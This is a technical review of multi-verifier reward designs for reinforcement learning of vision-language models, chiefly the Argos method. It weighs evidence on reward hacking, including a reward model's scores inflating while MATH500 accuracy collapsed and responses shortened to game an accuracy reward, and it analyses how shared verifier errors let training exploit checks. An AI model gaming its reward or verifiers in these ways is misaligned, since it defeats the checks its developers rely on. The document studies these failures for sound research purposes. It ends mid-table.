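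Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO's normalisation can erase the difference between earning one reward and earning two. Suppose a task has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the model gives two responses. If one response earns a total of 0 and the other 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the better response earns both rewards, for a total of 2, the advantages are the same. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward within the group before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. In five training runs on a task that required calling software tools, their method reached higher scores for both correctness and format.

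Summing rewards also hides trade-offs between them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same weighted total. In Argos, a correct response that scores 0.75 for grounding and 0.8 for reasoning gets the same reward as a correct response that scores 0.8 for grounding and 0.3 for reasoning. This is a fault only if the weights, which count grounding ten times as much as reasoning, don't reflect what the designers want.

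Normalising each verifier's scores separately can amplify noise, because it stretches them all to the same spread. A verifier that barely distinguishes the responses then gains influence, even though its small differences may be mostly noise. Normalising the sum can also amplify noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards vary in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation inflates the remaining differences. It therefore normalises each reward separately.

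### Bounded scores in place of a gate

A gate discards everything the extra verifiers could contribute about wrong answers. HERO, a method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested on text-only mathematics, keeps this information but limits its size. It uses a rule-based checker for the final answer and a reward model, which is a model trained on pairs of better and worse responses to give each response a quality score *s*. HERO sorts the responses into wrong and right with the checker, then rescales the quality scores within each class:

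wrong: −α + 2α × (*s* − min) / (max − min)

right: (1 − β) + 2β × (*s* − min) / (max − min)

With α and β both set to 0.05, wrong responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can change the order of responses within each group but can't rank a wrong response above a right one.

Tao and colleagues also show why such a restraint on the reward model is necessary. Training on its scores alone, using problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, led to reward hacking. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and then to almost zero. The same reward model caused no collapse on two sets of problems with easily checked answers.

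The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B, trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Training reward | Four benchmarks (%) | HardVerify-Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
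| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without question weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums did no better than the checker alone, even though they added a verifier. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the quality scores vary widely, but it beat the sums even without this feature. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so a difference of less than about eight points could be due to chance. HERO's 12-point lead over the checker is larger than that, but the effect of question weighting is smaller.

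Grading the wrong responses helped more than grading the right ones. Accuracy on HardVerify-Math was 62.2% with neither graded, 65.2% with only the right responses graded, and 68.4% with only the wrong ones graded. Argos grades only the right responses and gives every wrong one zero.

However, this result may not apply to Argos. Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because of their form, and those that Tao and colleagues tried recognised only 10% to 68% of the correct answers to hard-to-check problems. So some of the "wrong" responses that HERO graded highly were probably right. The language model that judges open-ended answers in Argos may make fewer errors of this kind, but each one leaves a correct response with no reward.

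HERO's bounds also offer less protection than they seem to if the optimiser divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. For example, if four wrong responses have quality scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6, HERO gives them rewards of −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05, but after the division their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. With this normalisation, when the verifier gives every response in a group the same verdict, the advantages depend only on the reward model's scores, and the bounds do not make them smaller.

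### Testing perception separately

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes PEARL, which tests whether the model can read the image. For each training question, GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of short questions about the visual facts that the solution needs. During training, the model first answers the checklist five times without reasoning, and a rule-based program marks the answers. If the average score *p* is zero, PEARL skips the training question. Otherwise the model answers the training question five times, and PEARL multiplies each advantage by *p* or 0.5, whichever is smaller. PEARL also trains the model on the checklist, with a weight of 0.1.

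This gate closes only if the model gets every checklist question wrong in all five attempts. With four questions, one correct answer out of twenty opens it. The multiplier is then 0.05, a tenth of its maximum, so in practice the multiplier does more than the gate to limit training on images the model can't read.

The model answers the checklist separately, so every response to the main question gets the same multiplier, and PEARL can't favour a grounded response over an ungrounded one in the same group. It can only reduce the effect of lucky answers on questions whose images the model misreads. But because GPT-4.1 set the checklist questions in advance, the model can't raise its score by choosing easy objects to mention, as it might in Argos.

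Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 44.2%. Adding training on the checklists raised this to 45.8%, changes to the filtering and regularisation raised it to 46.7%, and the gate and multiplier raised it to 47.9%. The last step raised accuracy by 3.0 points on MathVerse but lowered it by 2.1 on LogicVista, a logic test of about 400 questions. On WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, GRPO reduced reasoning errors but hardly changed perception errors, while PEARL reduced both.

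Much of the benefit seems to come from practising perception. The average was only 44.8% when the checklist training had zero weight. If the gate and multiplier were still active in that run, they helped little on their own. This fits the finding that tasks designed to train perception can teach a model to use the image without changing the reward for the main question.

Longer checklists built from detailed image descriptions covered more of each picture, but the model trained on them averaged 45.5%, compared with 47.9% for the shorter checklists under the same settings. Checks on details that don't matter for the answer may divert training from the details that do.

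### Choosing a verifier by question type

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) mostly avoids conflicts between verifiers by assigning different ones to different questions. Its method, HARMO, uses a rule-based check for questions with a definite answer and a reward model for open-ended ones, then adds terms for format and length. To compute the advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference in reward stays tiny in the advantage, unlike in Argos.

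Each experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 21,000 questions, 5,000 of them open-ended, and was repeated three times. Across five reasoning benchmarks, the starting model averaged 39.3%. Training with the reward model for every question raised this to 41.3%, and using rules where possible raised it to 43.1%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from replacing the reward model with rules on questions that rules could judge. Argos chooses its answer checks on the same principle.

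The length term addresses what Gulhane and Indurthi call reward hacking through brevity. During training, the accuracy reward rose while responses became shorter than those of the SFT checkpoint, and often incomplete. HARMO penalises a wrong response that is shorter than the shortest correct response in its group, with a cap on the penalty. This kept responses longer, but the average over the five benchmarks stayed at 43.1%. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 44.5% on MathVerse and fell from 25.9% to 24.1% on MATH-Vision. The unchanged average is a reason to doubt that brevity was causing many wrong answers.

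### Comparing the rules

The table shows how each rule treats disagreements and unanimous groups, assuming that the answer check itself is accurate.

| Rule | Can a wrong response outscore a correct one? | What separates responses if all are correct | What separates responses if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain weighted sum | Yes, depending on the weights | All the extra scores | All the extra scores |
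| Argos | No | Grounding and reasoning | Nothing |
| HERO | No | Reward model | Reward model |
| PEARL | No | Nothing, but the checklist still trains perception | Nothing, but the checklist still trains perception |
| HARMO, questions with definite answers | Only if format outweighs the answer | Format | Format |

Of these methods, only Argos checks where the response itself places objects in the image. This is the most direct attempt to reward grounding, but it also lets the model influence what the verifier checks. A designer could combine it with PEARL's approach by listing the relevant objects before training and checking how many each response locates. The model could then no longer score well by naming only one easy object, but this would require a reliable list for every image.

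### What the verifiers cost

Teacher models add computation to every training step. Under Argos, a group of eight responses with four points each could require 32 detections and 32 segmentations, plus eight calls to choose the scoring functions and up to eight to score the reasoning. Tan and colleagues used eight H100 and eight A100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning converged in about 80 steps. They don't state how much of the computation went to the verifiers. They also used the verifier before reinforcement learning to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning, and only about 3.1% of the generated responses were usable.

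Larger reward models don't necessarily improve accuracy. When Tao and colleagues replaced HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the four benchmarks but fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on HardVerify-Math. Gulhane and Indurthi replaced their 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 22-million-parameter one that measures how similar a response is to a reference answer. Their average over five benchmarks fell from 43.1% to 41.9%, which was still above the 41.3% they got by using the large reward model for every question.

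PEARL does most of the verification work outside the training loop, since GPT-4.1 writes each checklist once and a simple program marks the answers. On 16 H800 GPUs, Zhang and colleagues found that PEARL took less time to train than DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards questions on which every response gets the same reward. PEARL generates extra responses for the checklists, but it saves time by skipping questions that fail the gate and by keeping some groups of responses that DAPO would discard.

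## What did the direct comparison of aggregated and outcome-only rewards find?

Tan and colleagues base their claim about reward hacking on one small experiment with two training runs. Answer accuracy held steady under the Argos reward. Under an outcome-only reward, it fell by about four percentage points, and grounding accuracy fell much further. In a second experiment, removing parts of the Argos reward in turn made little difference on standard benchmarks.

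### Two runs from one checkpoint

Both runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to write coordinates next to the objects it mentions. Tan and colleagues trained it on a small subset of PixMo-Count, a dataset of questions about how many objects a photograph contains. One run used the Argos reward and the other rewarded only a correct count. They then tested both on 1,500 samples from Video-R1-CoT-165k, a collection of questions about images and videos. Microsoft's account describes the resulting charts, which cover steps 0, 5, 10 and 15, and gives these approximate values:

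| Measure | Both runs at step 0 | Outcome-only at step 15 | Argos at step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 or slightly higher |
| Grounding accuracy | 0.39 | 0.10 | just above 0.50 |

Under the outcome-only reward, answer accuracy declined steadily, while grounding accuracy rose slightly and then dropped sharply. Under Argos, grounding accuracy rose throughout, while answer accuracy rose slightly and then stayed roughly flat.

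The four-point gap in answer accuracy is about 60 of the 1,500 questions. If the two models' answers were independent, the 95% margin for a difference would be about ±3.6 points, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the gap. But Tan and colleagues report only one run per reward and no confidence intervals, so differences between random seeds might explain it. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

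The runs were also short. The main Argos model trained for about 80 steps in batches of 56. At that batch size, 15 steps would cover only 840 questions. With more training, the outcome-only run might have recovered, or the Argos run might have started to decline.

The published descriptions claim more than these results support. In January 2026, Microsoft wrote that accuracy with Argos "improved steadily", although in its own description of the chart, accuracy rises slightly and then stays roughly flat. It also wrote that the outcome-only model "learned to game the system" and increasingly ignored the videos. Neither Microsoft nor the paper reports a test with the videos removed or swapped, which could have shown whether the model ignored them. The paper's abstract states that without Argos, models "invariably collapse to ungrounded solutions" during reinforcement learning, but the evidence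 for "invariably" is a single run.

### What the grounding score can't show

The fall in grounding accuracy from 0.39 to 0.10 is far too large for sampling error to explain, but it is less clear what the model stopped doing.

Tan and colleagues don't describe a separate measure of grounding for this test, so the score is probably the one in the Argos reward or something close to it. Only the Argos run trained on that score. The score's rise to 0.50 shows that training improved what it rewarded, on new questions, but not that an independent judge, such as a person marking the objects by hand, would find the same improvement.

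The score is also a poor test for reward hacking in the Argos run, because it can rise when a model mentions fewer or easier objects. The paper doesn't report how many objects each response mentioned.

A different problem affects the outcome-only run: training might simply have made the model stop giving coordinates. One of the paper's supervised examples asks how many objects a picture contains. The response gives coordinates for a brown cylinder, a brown sphere, a gray cube and a yellow cube, and concludes that there are four objects. A response that listed the same objects without coordinates would be just as correct and would earn the same outcome-only reward.

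How much this matters depends on how the test scored responses without coordinates, which Tan and colleagues don't say. If it gave them zero, a model that still placed 39% of its points correctly but wrote points in only a quarter of its responses would have a grounding accuracy of about 0.10. In that case, the model would be writing coordinates less often but might see the image as well as before. If the test left those responses out of the average, the same figure would mean that the model had become much worse at placing its points.

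Dropping the coordinates wouldn't by itself be reward hacking. It could still be undesirable, because a response that marks each object is much easier for a user to check than one that only states a number.

The way the supervised examples were filtered probably helps explain the low starting score. Tan and colleagues kept an example if its best response scored at least 0.7 under the verifier. If they used the same weights as in reinforcement learning, a response with a correct answer and a perfect reasoning score would need only 37% of its points to be right to pass. The model may therefore have learned from examples with many misplaced points.

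### Forgetting or hacking?

The latest version of the paper discusses the two runs under the heading "OOD forgetting" (out-of-domain forgetting), which describes the result better than "reward hacking" does. Forgetting happens when training on one task erodes skills that the task doesn't use. Here the model was trained on counting in photographs and tested on many other things, including events in videos.

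Narrow training can cause this kind of loss without any hacking. For example, training on coordinate scenes alone made a model worse at ordinary visual questions, and mixing in these questions prevented the drop.

The choice of test data makes forgetting still more likely. Tan and colleagues drew their main reinforcement-learning data from Video-R1-260K, a companion dataset to the test set, and describe the supervised data as coming from the same dataset. The 1,500 test samples may therefore share sources, or even questions, with the examples used to train the SFT checkpoint. If so, the test would be out-of-domain for the counting stage but would partly measure how well each run retained what supervised fine-tuning had taught. Any overlap helps both runs equally at the start, so it doesn't explain the gap between them on its own.

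Tan and colleagues publish neither a reward curve nor counting accuracy on new photographs, so we cannot establish that the model hacked its reward. The published curves fit two explanations. The model may have hacked the reward by learning to guess small numbers, because small counts are common in the training set. Its reward would then rise, but it would do badly on new photographs with many objects. Alternatively, the model may have become better at counting in new photographs and worse at answering questions about videos, in which case it learned the task but forgot other things.

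It is also unclear whether poor grounding would help a model earn reward for counting. Marking each object with a point should make it harder to count one twice or miss one. If so, a model that stopped marking points would tend to lose reward. It might gain reward if writing coordinates wasted effort or introduced mistakes. Comparing the rewards of responses with and without points to the same question could test this.

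The best reply on behalf of Argos is that the outcome-only run's fall in answer accuracy doesn't depend on the grounding score. Both runs started from the same model, used the same dataset and rewarded correct counts. The Argos run kept its accuracy on the test questions while the outcome-only run lost some, even though the Argos run also rewarded other criteria, which might have been expected to reduce its accuracy.

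This reply still gives a developer who has only counting questions to train on, and who wants to keep the model's other abilities, some reason to try the Argos reward. That developer may not care much whether the damage the reward prevents counts as hacking or forgetting.

It matters for the explanation, however, and so for what to expect elsewhere. Argos rewards the model for continuing to locate objects, as supervised fine-tuning had taught it to do. The extra reward might work mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point. If so, simpler ways of limiting forgetting might work as well, and Argos might offer little protection against a model that had found a real loophole in its answer check. Grounding accuracy under Argos also rose by more than ten points while answer accuracy hardly changed. If poor grounding had been causing wrong answers, this improvement should have produced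 more correct ones, though 15 steps may be too few for that.

### Removing the reward terms one at a time

Tan and colleagues ran a second comparison on about 1,500 training samples, combining part of PixMo-Count with images from Video-R1. They again started from the SFT checkpoint but trained for fewer steps than in the main run. One version used the full reward for answers, grounding and reasoning. Another omitted the reasoning score, and a third omitted both the reasoning and grounding scores, leaving an outcome-only reward.

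The table gives accuracy or task success in percent on eight benchmarks. The EB-Alfred figures are approximate because they were calculated from the averages in the last row. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between the full and outcome-only versions, calculated as if their results were independent. It covers only the benchmarks whose size the paper reports.

| Benchmark | Full Argos | Without reasoning score | Outcome only | Margin |
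|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 57.6 | 56.9 | 55.8 | ±2.2 |
| MindCube, small version (spatial layout from several views) | 37.2 | 36.3 | 36.3 | ±4.2 |
| CV-Bench (spatial relations, counting and depth) | 79.5 | 76.9 | 77.5 | ±2.2 |
| CounterCurate (left/right and up/down) | 81.9 | 81.9 | 82.5 | – |
| HallusionBench (illusions and false assumptions) | 49.1 | 48.7 | 48.0 | ±4.1 |
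| SugarCrepe (captions with subtle errors) | 88.0 | 87.5 | 86.7 | ±1.1 |
| EB-Alfred (simulated household tasks) | about 14 | about 14 | about 13 | ±5.5 |
| EB-Habitat (simulated rearrangement of objects) | 18.8 | 17.8 | 18.4 | – |
| Unweighted average | 53.3 | 52.5 | 52.3 | |

The full reward beat the outcome-only reward on seven of the eight benchmarks, but by an average of only one point. On the eighth, CounterCurate, the outcome-only version scored highest. Tan and colleagues point out that CounterCurate tests only left/right and up/down relations and is simpler than HallusionBench and SugarCrepe.

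Most of the differences are within their margins of error. On EB-Alfred, which has about 300 tasks, a one-point difference corresponds to three tasks, and the margin is more than ±5 points. That margin may be somewhat too wide, because the scores are probably averages over repeated attempts. The main results include a score of 0.7% on a category of about 50 tasks, which isn't possible with one attempt per task. Even with three independent attempts per task, the margin would still be about ±3.2 points.

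SugarCrepe is the exception. It has 7,512 questions, so its margin of error is smaller than the 1.3-point difference. This is the best evidence in the table that the extra terms helped, but one such result among eight benchmarks isn't very surprising.

The consistency across benchmarks is mildly encouraging for Argos. If each benchmark were an independent coin toss, one of the two versions would win at least seven out of eight about 7% of the time. But all of a version's scores come from one training run, so if that run happened to produce a slightly better model, several scores would rise together.

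The main Argos model gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary for reasons other than the reward. It used the same reward as the full version in this comparison but trained on about 4,500 samples, three times as many. Compared with that version, it scored 1.6 points lower on BLINK, 1.6 lower on SugarCrepe and 1.3 lower on CV-Bench, but 3.4 higher on CounterCurate and 2.4 higher on MindCube. These differences are at least as large as most of those in the table. They come from a change in the amount and mixture of training data, so they don't measure the effect of random seeds alone.

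Another oddity is that grounding, which was added first, helped less than the reasoning score. Adding grounding to the outcome-only reward raised the average by just 0.2 points. Scores rose on BLINK, HallusionBench, SugarCrepe and EB-Alfred, but fell on CV-Bench, CounterCurate and EB-Habitat. On the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which the paper also lists separately, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.5%. Adding the reasoning score then raised the overall average by 0.8 points, and the three-dimensional score to 82.3%.

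The main run gave grounding ten times the weight of reasoning, so one would expect grounding to matter more. GRPO may have magnified the reasoning score in groups that otherwise tied, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Tan and colleagues conclude that the grounding term helps across hallucination, spatial and embodied tasks, but these figures only weakly support this.

The results within EB-Habitat's categories are no clearer. A grounding reward should help on tasks that describe objects by their appearance, and success on these rose from 11.3% with the outcome-only reward to 12.7% with grounding added and 15.3% with the full reward. On long tasks, success fell from 6.7% to 6.0% and 4.0% across the same three versions.

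This second comparison provides no direct evidence about hacking, because it includes neither the training reward nor grounding accuracy. It also omits the SFT checkpoint's scores, so readers can't tell whether the outcome-only version lost accuracy during training or just gained less.

In the two-run experiment, training on counting alone with an outcome-only reward left a gap of about four points after 15 steps. In the direct comparison, which trained on more varied images, the average gap was one point. Forgetting would produce this pattern, since varied questions exercise more of the model's skills. But the two experiments used different tests and may have differed in length, so the contrast is only weak evidence that forgetting caused the fall in the two-run experiment.

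### Which part of Argos deserves the credit?

Even a large, repeatable difference between Argos and an outcome-only reward wouldn't show that the benefit came from combining several verifiers, because the two-run experiment introduced the grounding check, the reasoning check, the choice of scoring functions and the gate all at once. Any reward for accurate coordinates might have kept grounding accuracy from falling.

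The version without the reasoning score comes closest to separating these parts, since it uses only the answer and grounding checks. Its average was almost the same as the outcome-only version's. But Tan and colleagues didn't report its grounding accuracy, so we can't tell whether adding one check is enough to prevent the collapse. They also didn't compare the gate with a plain weighted sum, or the adaptive choice of scoring functions with a fixed one. Counting questions about photographs would be a poor test of that choice, because almost every response needs the same answer and grounding checks.

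The paper's main benchmark results can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models they compare differ in much more than their reward. On CounterCurate, the main Argos model scored 85.3%, compared with 61.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 63.6% for Video-R1, another model trained with reinforcement learning. But Argos had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 85,000 examples with coordinates, which neither of the others had seen in that form. The outcome-only version from the second comparison started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and scored 82.5%, achieving most of the improvement over the original model without any reward for grounding.

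The same is true of EB-Habitat, where the original model scored 9.0%, the outcome-only version 18.4% and the main Argos model 20.7%. Much of the improvement on these two benchmarks therefore seems to come from the supervised examples. Argos may have contributed to that part of the improvement, since Tan and colleagues used it to select those examples, but it did so as a filter for training data and not as a reward.

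## Does theory predict that more verifiers make a reward harder to exploit?

Tan and colleagues argue mathematically that the chance of the combined score favouring a clearly worse answer falls exponentially as verifiers are added. But their proof assumes that a verifier's errors don't favour any particular kind of answer. Reward hacking depends on errors that do, so the proof doesn't cover it. Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that extra verifiers often help, but much less when the verifiers make the same mistakes.

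### The theorem

Suppose that each answer *a* has *m* true qualities, *R*₁(*a*) to *R*ₘ(*a*), such as its grounding and the soundness of its reasoning. Verifier *i* reports one of these qualities with an error:

reported score = *f*(*R*ᵢ(*a*)) + *ε*ᵢ(*a*)

The function *f* may stretch or compress the scale but must keep the order. The errors must be independent, have the same average for every answer, and have a limited spread, which σ measures. Training uses the weighted sum of the reported scores.

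One answer is clearly worse than another if it is worse on all *m* qualities by at least a fixed margin. Let *d* be the smallest gap that this margin leaves between the two answers' expected scores from any one verifier. Lemma 1 states that the clearly worse answer gets an equal or higher total with a probability of at most:

exp(−*Cm*), where *C* = (*d*²/4σ²) × (smallest weight/largest weight)²

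The logic is the same as for averaging repeated measurements. The better answer is ahead on every quality, so with equal weights its expected lead grows in proportion to *m*. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of *m*.

Lemma 2 extends this to a group of *n* responses. At most *n* − 1 of them can be clearly worse than another response in the group, and each of these has at most an exp(−*Cm*) chance of outscoring the better one. By a union bound, which adds these chances, the top-scoring response is clearly worse than another in the group with probability at most (*n* − 1)exp(−*Cm*).

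The theorem then moves from the group to all possible answers. Tan and colleagues call an answer Pareto-optimal if no possible answer is clearly better. If the model gives such an answer with probability β, they conclude that the top-scoring response is Pareto-optimal with a probability of at least:

[1 − (1 − β)ⁿ] × [1 − (*n* − 1)exp(−*Cm*)]

The left-hand factor is the chance that the group contains a Pareto-optimal answer at all.

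### What the bound gives for three verifiers

Tan and colleagues bound the errors with Hoeffding's lemma, which gives σ = 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. The table assumes a gap *d* of 0.5 (half the scale) and a group of eight responses.

| Number of verifiers | Weights | Upper limit on the chance that the top-scoring response is clearly worse than another |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal | 3.31 |
| 3 | 1, 1 and 0.1, as in Argos | 6.95 |
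| 8 | Equal | 0.95 |
| 20 | Equal | 0.047 |

The limits for three verifiers are uninformative because they exceed 1, which no probability can. Getting the limit below 1 takes at least eight equal verifiers, and getting it below 5% takes at least 20. With three equal verifiers, even widening the gap to 0.8 leaves the limit at 1.03.

The limit of 6.95 for the Argos weights is higher than necessary because the proof uses only the smallest and largest weights. Using all three lowers the limit to 4.04. By that measure, the three Argos verifiers are equivalent to about 2.2 equally weighted ones.

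Without measurements of the verifiers' errors, the theorem gives no reason to expect three verifiers to rank responses reliably. Argos may still rank them well, because its verifiers' errors may be much smaller than the worst case that Hoeffding's lemma allows.

### Problems with the wider guarantee

The step from the group to all possible answers contains a mistake. Suppose that only three answers are possible, with these true qualities:

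| Answer | Grounding | Reasoning | Total | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Half the time |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Half the time |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | Never |

With a margin of 0.5, C is clearly better than B but not A, because C leads A in grounding by only 0.4. A therefore counts as Pareto-optimal and B doesn't. A group of eight contains A 99.6% of the time, so the theorem implies that, if the verifiers make no errors, the winner is Pareto-optimal at least 99.6% of the time. But B has a higher total than A and wins whenever it appears, so the winner is Pareto-optimal only 0.4% of the time. Lemma 2 rules out clearly better alternatives only within the group, and the group never contains C.

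The example also shows that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since answer A meets it with a reasoning score of 0. A response with perfect grounding and a wrong answer would also meet it, because no other response can beat its grounding score by the margin.

The gate in Argos should exclude such responses, and Tan and colleagues add a corollary for it. The corollary requires every response's expected answer score to be more than some distance γ from the gate's threshold τ, and a good response's expected score to be at least τ + γ. But Argos sets τ to 1, the highest possible score, so no response can reach τ + γ. The corollary then guarantees only that the probability of choosing a good response is at least zero.

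A threshold of 0.5 would repair this without changing how the gate works, since the answer score is always 0 or 1. The corollary would still be uninformative. It includes a factor for the chance that all *n* responses land on the correct side of the gate:

1 − 2*n* × exp(−γ²/2σ²)

With eight responses and γ and σ both at 0.5, this factor is −8.7. A direct calculation is more useful. If the answer check is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it classifies all eight responses correctly 85% of the time.

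Finally, the theorem concerns only the top-scoring response, whereas GRPO can reinforce several responses in a group, including correct but ungrounded ones.

### The assumption that excludes reward hacking

The main problem is the assumption that the average error is the same for every response, and a tighter bound wouldn't solve it. If a verifier scores any response with a certain feature 0.6 too high, perhaps because it only checks for keywords, that response can outscore one whose true quality is 0.5 higher. If every verifier makes this mistake, adding more of them makes the wrong ranking more certain, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the shared one.

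Many verifiers also give the same response the same score every time. For example, an object detector that mistakes a particular lamp for a cup will normally do so again. Its error on that response is a fixed number, and the assumption would require that number to be the same for every response. It is more natural to treat the errors as varying across responses, but they could then follow a pattern that the model can learn, which the theorem assumes they don't.

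Tan and colleagues write that their estimators can be "noisy, biased and correlated with each other", but they assume that the bias is equal for all answers and that any correlation between the scores comes from correlation between the true qualities, not from shared verifier errors.

The theorem also fits verifiers that all measure the same thing better than verifiers that each measure something different, like those in Argos. Suppose a response has a correct answer and consistent reasoning but mentions objects that aren't there. Only the grounding check is likely to lower its score. The other verifiers add error to the total without helping to distinguish this response from a well-grounded one. With the same gap and spread as before, the upper bound on the probability of ranking the two responses wrongly is 0.78 with the grounding check alone and 0.88 with all three verifiers under the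 Argos weights.

The better argument for combining different checks is that they cover different faults. A grounding check can catch faults that an answer check doesn't test for, and one fairly accurate check may be enough to discourage them. But the improvement is not exponential, and only one check guards against each kind of fault.

### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Suppose three verifiers each pass a bad response 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three pass it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If their errors coincide completely, all three pass it 20% of the time, and the second and third verifiers contribute nothing.

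The difference matters most on hard questions. If only 10% of a model's responses are good and all of these pass, independent errors also let through bad responses amounting to 0.72% of all responses, so about 7% of the passing responses are bad. If the errors coincide, the bad responses that pass amount to 18% of all responses and 64% of the passing ones.

These rates describe the model before training. Training makes responses that pass more likely, so it shifts the model towards mistakes that all three verifiers miss. Even if the verifiers err independently, sampling eight responses to each of 1,000 such questions would produce about 58 bad responses that pass all three checks. If those responses share a feature that the model can learn to reproduce, the original 0.8% is a poor guide to how often the verifiers will be wrong later.

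The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start of training can still determine whether correctness improves. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, simulated training with a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. When the starting share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so when the share is large, training can increase it further. The exact thresholds are specific to this simulation, but they suggest that an imperfect second verifier could prevent hacking by lowering the starting share.

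How much overlap is there in practice? A common measure converts *k* verifiers whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

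As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. For normally distributed errors with this correlation, the effective number replaces *m* in the Argos bound. With a gap of 0.5 and a group of eight, the bound would then stay above 3.6 no matter how many verifiers one added.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared language models that choose the better of two text responses. Three leading models from different developers were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

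Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent members from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, which suggests that the members' accuracy matters as well as their independence.

Both papers tested judges on fixed sets of text, not as rewards. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that nobody had yet tested methods for combining correlated judges in reinforcement learning. The verifiers in Argos, which include an object detector and an exact-match rule, also differ more from each other than nine language models do, so their errors may overlap less. But Tan and colleagues don't report any correlations, and small or blurred objects could mislead both the detector and the larger VLM.

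### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Earlier work on language models tested a setting closer to the theorem's. Researchers trained several reward models to measure the same thing, combined their scores, and used a separate, usually larger reward model as the oracle.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an ensemble almost always beat a single reward model. When the researchers sampled many answers and picked the one with the highest combined score, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization if 25% of the training labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, avoided it. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

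If Argos used the lowest score instead of a weighted average, a response would have to satisfy every check to earn a high reward. But a good response would also get a low reward whenever the least reliable verifier wrongly scored it low, which is a greater risk when the verifiers measure different things.

Enlarging an ensemble seems to stop helping quickly. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three reward models because earlier research had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth.

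Shared errors help explain this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed from the start of pre-training with ensembles that differed only in their final fine-tuning. Both kinds beat individual models, and the first kind generalised better. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

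A more recent study, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), examined image generators trained with rewards for attractive images and for images that match the prompt. Combining several rewards only partly prevented hacking, and training tended to produce images with visible artifacts across reward models. Adding a reward that detects artifacts made the images more realistic and reduced hacking. This supports the argument from coverage, because the added reward targeted a weakness that the existing rewards shared.

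### Over-crediting does more harm than under-crediting

A verifier can over-credit bad responses or under-credit good ones. Averaging treats the two errors alike, but they affect training differently. Over-crediting can reinforce bad behaviour, while under-crediting mostly misses chances to reinforce good behaviour.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the difference on a text task. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a computer's access policy allowed or blocked an action, citing some of ten features such as the user's role. Each policy covered 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true score rewarded explanations for citing those features and no others.

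The researchers trained copies of one starting model, each with a different verifier, for 150 steps and tested them on 96 cases from unseen policies. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Training reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
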